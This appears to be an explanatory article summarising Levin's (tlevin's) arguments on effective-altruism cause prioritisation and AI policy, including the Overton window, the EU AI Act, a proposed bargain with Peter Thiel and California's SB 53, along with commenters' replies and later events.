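The last factor is neglectedness. An extra dollar is a larger share of a small budget than of a big one.

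In early 2025 Levin wrote, admitting some exaggeration, that the concept of neglectedness "has been a disaster for EA". He thought it was useful for scanning thousands of possible causes, but only as a clue to tractability, since someone has probably already tried the best ideas where a lot of money has been spent. He argued that this clue can mislead because people often spend money badly, and that the formula replaces one hard question, what more money would achieve, with two others that are no easier. He wanted people to look directly at what could be done now, and to stop rejecting projects just because the field was crowded.

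His examples came from crowded fields. Open Philanthropy had supported Nobel Prize-winning work on protein design, even though the world spends over $2 trillion on scientific research. In American politics, which is also full of money, effective altruists had started or funded polling and message-testing work that outcompeted established organisations.

In 2024 Levin had made a rough calculation about political spending that illustrates this way of thinking. He valued the better result in that year's presidential election at $10 billion, for the sake of argument, and took a pessimistic view of what votes cost:

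| Spending | Decisive votes gained | Chance of a close enough result needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Next $90 million | 3,000 | 0.9% |
| Next $900 million | 10,000 | 9% |

He guessed that the first two amounts were worth spending and the third was not. But each extra vote costs more as spending rises, so even this calculation depends on how much has already been spent.

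Several commenters defended neglectedness. One argued that every neglected field is part of a larger, crowded one, so successes within science or politics are weak evidence against the concept. In response to the argument that polling on AI safety was a good thing to fund because nobody else was doing it, Levin agreed that it had been highly neglected. David Moss thought the concept was useful for comparing broad causes but less necessary for judging a specific project. Levin suspected the opposite, because it matters a lot whether someone has already tried a specific project.

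The best reply was that a donor also needs to know whether someone else will solve the problem if the donor doesn't. Levin first asked what this added, then edited his comment to concede that it "seems quite relevant". He relies on the same consideration when he advises small donors to look for good projects that large funders can't or won't support.

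## What has he argued about AI policy?

Many of Levin's public arguments about AI policy concern how much regulation advocates should ask for, and how soon. He states on his forum profile, tlevin, that he posts in a personal capacity unless he notes otherwise, so his arguments there should not be read as Coefficient Giving's policy.

### Small gains and the Overton window

On 30 April 2024, Levin argued in *tlevin's Shortform* that people working on AI safety policy relied too much on the idea that radical proposals make moderate ones look more acceptable. Some advocates make radical proposals hoping to widen the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in politics take seriously at a given time.

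He thought a radical proposal could also discredit its author, the author's allies and their more modest ideas. Policymakers have very little time for any one proposal, so they judge it by signs of credibility and consensus, and may come to associate a whole movement with its strangest demand. He thought the Overton window metaphor made this danger easy to overlook, because people trying to open a real window don't accidentally close it.

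Levin preferred the image of a ratchet. In his experience, the more effective people in Washington look for small gains that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for next time. He later added that such gains are hard to reverse. He acknowledged that an ideal movement might use both approaches and that he didn't know of much systematic evidence for either. He asked for academic studies because each side can pick case studies that suit it.

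A commenter who claimed long experience in Washington disagreed, arguing that big requests currently do better there. The commenter said that Congress now passes few bills, and that those are either transformative, like Obamacare, or huge packages that it can't avoid passing. But the commenter also noted that many small proposals get added to these packages, which is one way for Levin's approach to work.

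Another commenter, Akash, had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety community what annoyed them about meetings. None complained about radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why their proposal was stuck, for instance because a committee had to approve it. Akash concluded that advocates do more damage by being uninformed, rude or vague about what they want than by having radical ideas. This is the most direct evidence in the discussion, but it is informal, and policymakers who think a group is extreme may never agree to meet with it.

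Levin answered that radical proposals are harder to explain well and usually harder to carry out. Amending export-control law is fairly simple, while creating an agency to license the training of AI models is not. He agreed with Akash that some public warnings had helped, such as the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, but these didn't involve radical demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky did make such a demand in his 2023 article in Time, where he proposed destroying rogue data centres by airstrike if necessary. Levin regularly heard people bring up "bombing datacenters". Sometimes this seemed to make milder ideas look reasonable, and sometimes people used it as evidence that safety advocates wanted crazy things. Often they took it as a sign that the advocates were socially clumsy and didn't understand how politics works.

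He was less sure about the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in the 2024 discussion he was "confused" about whether it had done more good than harm. Earlier, while discussing European policy after the AI Act agreement, he had credited the letter with starting a public conversation that made another group's meetings with policymakers more productive. Advocates of radical proposals hope for a similar effect.

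Tyler Johnston offered the research Levin had asked for. In experiments on anchoring, an extreme first number pulls people's later judgements towards it. Other work suggests that people may hide unpopular opinions until someone else voices them. Some studies find a "radical flank effect", where radical activism raises public support for moderate demands, though others find the opposite. Levin, posting as tlevin, called this "pretty compelling". It doesn't refute him, because he was mostly worried about how busy officials would react, rather than about public support. But he had no comparable studies to support his own view.

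The ratchet also depends on having time to build on small gains. Levin thought that even if transformative AI was only five years away, advocates would be better placed in 2029 if they had small wins in 2024 and 2026. He accepted that without that time, it would be better to "take a 2% shot" at the policy that would really work. People who expect dangerous AI very soon therefore have less reason to follow his advice.

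Later writers have attacked the concern with respectability more directly. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argued that most policymakers have never heard of the extinction risk from superintelligence, so the main job is to inform them. On this view, advocates who worry about the Overton window are solving the wrong problem. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* argues that people greatly overestimate their ability to predict the indirect effects of what they say. If so, neither Levin nor advocates of radical proposals can be confident about whether such a proposal will widen the window or backfire.

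### What happened to his example

Levin's main example of a ratchet was a requirement in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI that developers of the most powerful models give the government information about them. He argued that the government would now have an office that collected this information, staff who knew how to use it and the legal authority to demand it, and that a later government could expand these instead of starting from nothing.

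He didn't name the office, but he most likely meant the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The order gave the task to Commerce, and the bureau, which also runs export controls, drafted a detailed reporting rule in 2024.

President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, another order three days later effectively ended the requirements for safety testing. Levin had described small gains as hard to reverse, but a new president was able to reverse this one without Congress. An act of Congress would have been harder to repeal, but also much harder to pass.

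The US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, did better, surviving under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a national security risk, and the White House began discussing government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to give the government early access to their new models, and Platformer reported that the center would review them.

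This partly supports Levin, because the administration already had a body that could take on the work when it changed its mind. But a sudden advance in AI caused the change, not a series of small requests. The companies gave access by agreement, and the legal duty to report, which was the gain Levin had described, no longer existed.

### The EU's AI Act

Levin followed European policy as part of his job, though he warned readers that he was no expert on it. His longest piece on the subject, *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* (tlevin, 2023), came out a week after negotiators settled the main terms of the law. Koen Holtman, a European reader, called it a "pretty good summary".

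His opinion of the Act had changed several times that year. In a comment, tlevin set out how:

- **April to June:** The Act looked more relevant to advanced AI than he had expected, and he hoped it would pass.
- **July to September:** He came to think that much of its value would depend on implementation. The same text could lead to rules that reduced the main risks, or merely impose costs on companies at many points.
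- **November:** France and Germany wanted to remove the parts he cared about, and he feared that the Act might not achieve much after all.
- **December:** Negotiators found a way to concentrate the burden on the most dangerous models, and he was hopeful again.

The compromise created a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risks". The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. Developers must evaluate these models, try to make them misbehave, manage the risks and monitor serious incidents.

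Levin thought the EU had moderate leverage over American companies, since it accounted for about 17% of the world economy. Companies would probably comply with rules that were sensible and not too expensive, but they might fight badly designed or very costly ones in court or leave the European market. He expected rules about training to have the most influence abroad. A company can easily offer Europeans a different version of a chatbot, but training a separate model for them would cost too much.

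Because the law left so much detail to be decided later, he encouraged people worried about catastrophic risks to work for the EU's new AI Office or join European standard-setting bodies, which had few members focused on the most advanced models. He also questioned the common advice that even Europeans could do more good in Washington.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. In May 2026, EU institutions provisionally agreed on amendments meant to simplify compliance, according to DLA Piper's *EU bodies reach provisional agreement on AI Act* (2026).

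### Regulation that backfires

Levin's hopes for the Act depended on governments being able to regulate AI well enough to make regulation worthwhile. Someone on the EA Forum had argued that they can't, and that advocating AI regulation therefore does more harm than good. Their examples included NEPA, the American law that requires environmental reviews of federal projects, which critics blame for long delays.

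Levin agreed that some regulations backfire. But he replied that to draw a conclusion about AI from cases like NEPA, a critic would have to show that such failures are more common than the successes or more similar to AI. He counted the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-damaging CFCs among the successes. He also thought the post had confused two claims, a mistake he recognised from his "own libertarian past". In his view, it gave good reasons to expect governments to regulate AI badly if left alone, but it didn't follow that people should stop advocating specific, better rules.

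His best point was that other people will push for bad regulations whatever safety advocates do. If the advocates stay silent, lawmakers will probably regulate without their advice. But speaking up only helps if the advice is good and lawmakers follow it, and his list of successful laws can't show that either condition holds.

### A bargain with Peter Thiel

Levin also looked for rules that a strong opponent of regulation might accept. The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has linked effective altruism to the Antichrist. According to *EA as Antichrist*, Thiel believes that technological progress has nearly stopped outside computing, and that a society without growth will turn to conflict and tyranny. He fears a world government that promises "peace and safety" but delivers stagnation. He therefore sees people who want to regulate AI worldwide in the name of safety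 as helping to create such a government.

Thiel expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s. He also thinks some "apocalyptic fears" about it deserve to be taken seriously. Levin saw room for a deal in this combination. As tlevin, he proposed that governments should:

- leave AI almost unregulated if its effects are on the scale of the 1990s internet, which he put at about 10% of extra economic growth in total
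- regulate aggressively any AI that could cause a catastrophe
- require tests of the most advanced models before release, to find out which kind they are.

The thresholds would be very high, and Levin thought no model available at the time would reach them. The tests would be cheap and would check for specific dangers, such as a model that schemes against its developers, improves itself or helps terrorists make biological weapons. He compared this to the "if-then" policies of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which require certain safeguards only if a model shows a specific dangerous ability.

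Matrice Jacobine, replying to tlevin, doubted that the two kinds of AI can be separated, because modern AI systems are general and a model that is useful across the economy may also be dangerous. Jacobine noted that existing models already had some ability in biology while adding almost nothing to economic growth.

Levin thought this compared test scores in biology with real effects on the economy. As far as he knew, models that did well on biology tests weren't yet much help in a real laboratory. He would be surprised if AI enabled amateurs to outdo the world's best weapons scientists before it helped ordinary professionals do their jobs somewhat better. Labour accounts for about two thirds of the economy, so automating the easiest 15% of work by market value would add roughly 10% to output. He expected that level of automation to come before a world-ending weapon, particularly because making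 one takes physical work that AI handles badly. He conceded the order could be reversed.

His answer is plausible for biological weapons, but Mythos is a harder case. It alarmed the government when AI was still far from adding 10% to the economy, and its ability to find software weaknesses helps companies repair their software as well as helping attackers. Breaking into computers is much less dangerous than killing billions of people, so Mythos doesn't show that Levin's two kinds of AI always arrive together. But it suggests that some models will be both commercially valuable and dangerous, and a threshold would then have to restrict their commercial uses along with the dangerous ones.

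Levin admitted that Thiel might reject the deal as a "nanny state" proposal or as something that would slide into totalitarianism, and this now looks likely. Fortune (2026) reported in July on an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe that imagines the Antichrist as a kindly technocrat who uses existential risk to justify sweeping powers. An official who decides which AI models are safe enough to release would match that description fairly closely.

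### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the AI safety law SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Levin published a guide to it the same day, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and called the law "a pretty great step" that he hoped later laws would build on.

The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. In Levin's summary, these companies must:

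- publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks
- publish a report on each model's risks and on how far outside evaluators were involved
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days
- protect employees who report serious dangers or violations
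- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies may redact what they publish to protect things such as trade secrets. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

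Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* matches most of this and adds that companies have only 24 hours to report an incident that threatens the public imminently. It makes the frameworks sound stricter by saying that they show alignment with national and international standards. Levin was more careful and quoted the law, which requires companies to describe how they "approach" such standards. A company could satisfy that with a fairly weak policy, as long as it published the policy and kept to it.

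One reader worried that the ban on misleading statements might discourage companies from discussing risks, since saying nothing is the safest way to comply. Levin pointed out that the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and that companies have to publish their risk assessments anyway. The reader replied that companies don't have to discuss the risks in interviews or blog posts, and may now be more cautious there. Levin agreed that the incentive exists but thought the ban did more good than harm, provided the required reports turn out to be detailed enough.

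The requirement to publish frameworks took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AI Directory. Levin had warned that Congress could still override the law. In spring 2026 the Trump administration was pressing for a moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the moratorium seemed even less likely to pass than before, according to Platformer.

### What powerful institutions believe

Plans like these depend on knowing what governments and companies will accept. In February 2025, Levin published a warning about people who claim to know this. Several governments had just changed hands, and political debate had shifted from catastrophic risk towards innovation and national competition. People in AI governance were searching official statements for hints. For example, Trump's new executive order mentioned "human flourishing", which could have signaled concern about superintelligence or only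 interest in AI's benefits for medicine and the economy.

Levin imagined an insider, Alice, who reports that a powerful institution agrees with her more than outsiders think. He gave several reasons to discount her report, though she may know things outsiders don't. The people she knows there probably resemble her, or she may have persuaded them herself. They also benefit from letting her think they are on her side, because she is then more likely to help them. Alice also has her own motives. Praising the institution may get her a better hearing, and she can raise money and recruit staff more easily if people believe it is open to influence.

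He thought these biases were weaker in someone who reports that an institution disagrees with them, though that person might be trying to win over the institution's rivals. He didn't recommend ignoring either kind of report, but he thought that before an important decision, people should consider how much such biases might be affecting what they hear and give somewhat more weight to their own reading of the evidence.

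The advice is useful to grantmakers, who often hear from applicants that some office in Washington is ready to listen. It also applies to Levin's own impression of what effective people in Washington do, which rests partly on contacts and experience that readers can't check. A commenter added that an institution's average opinion may matter much less than the opinions of the few people who run it.
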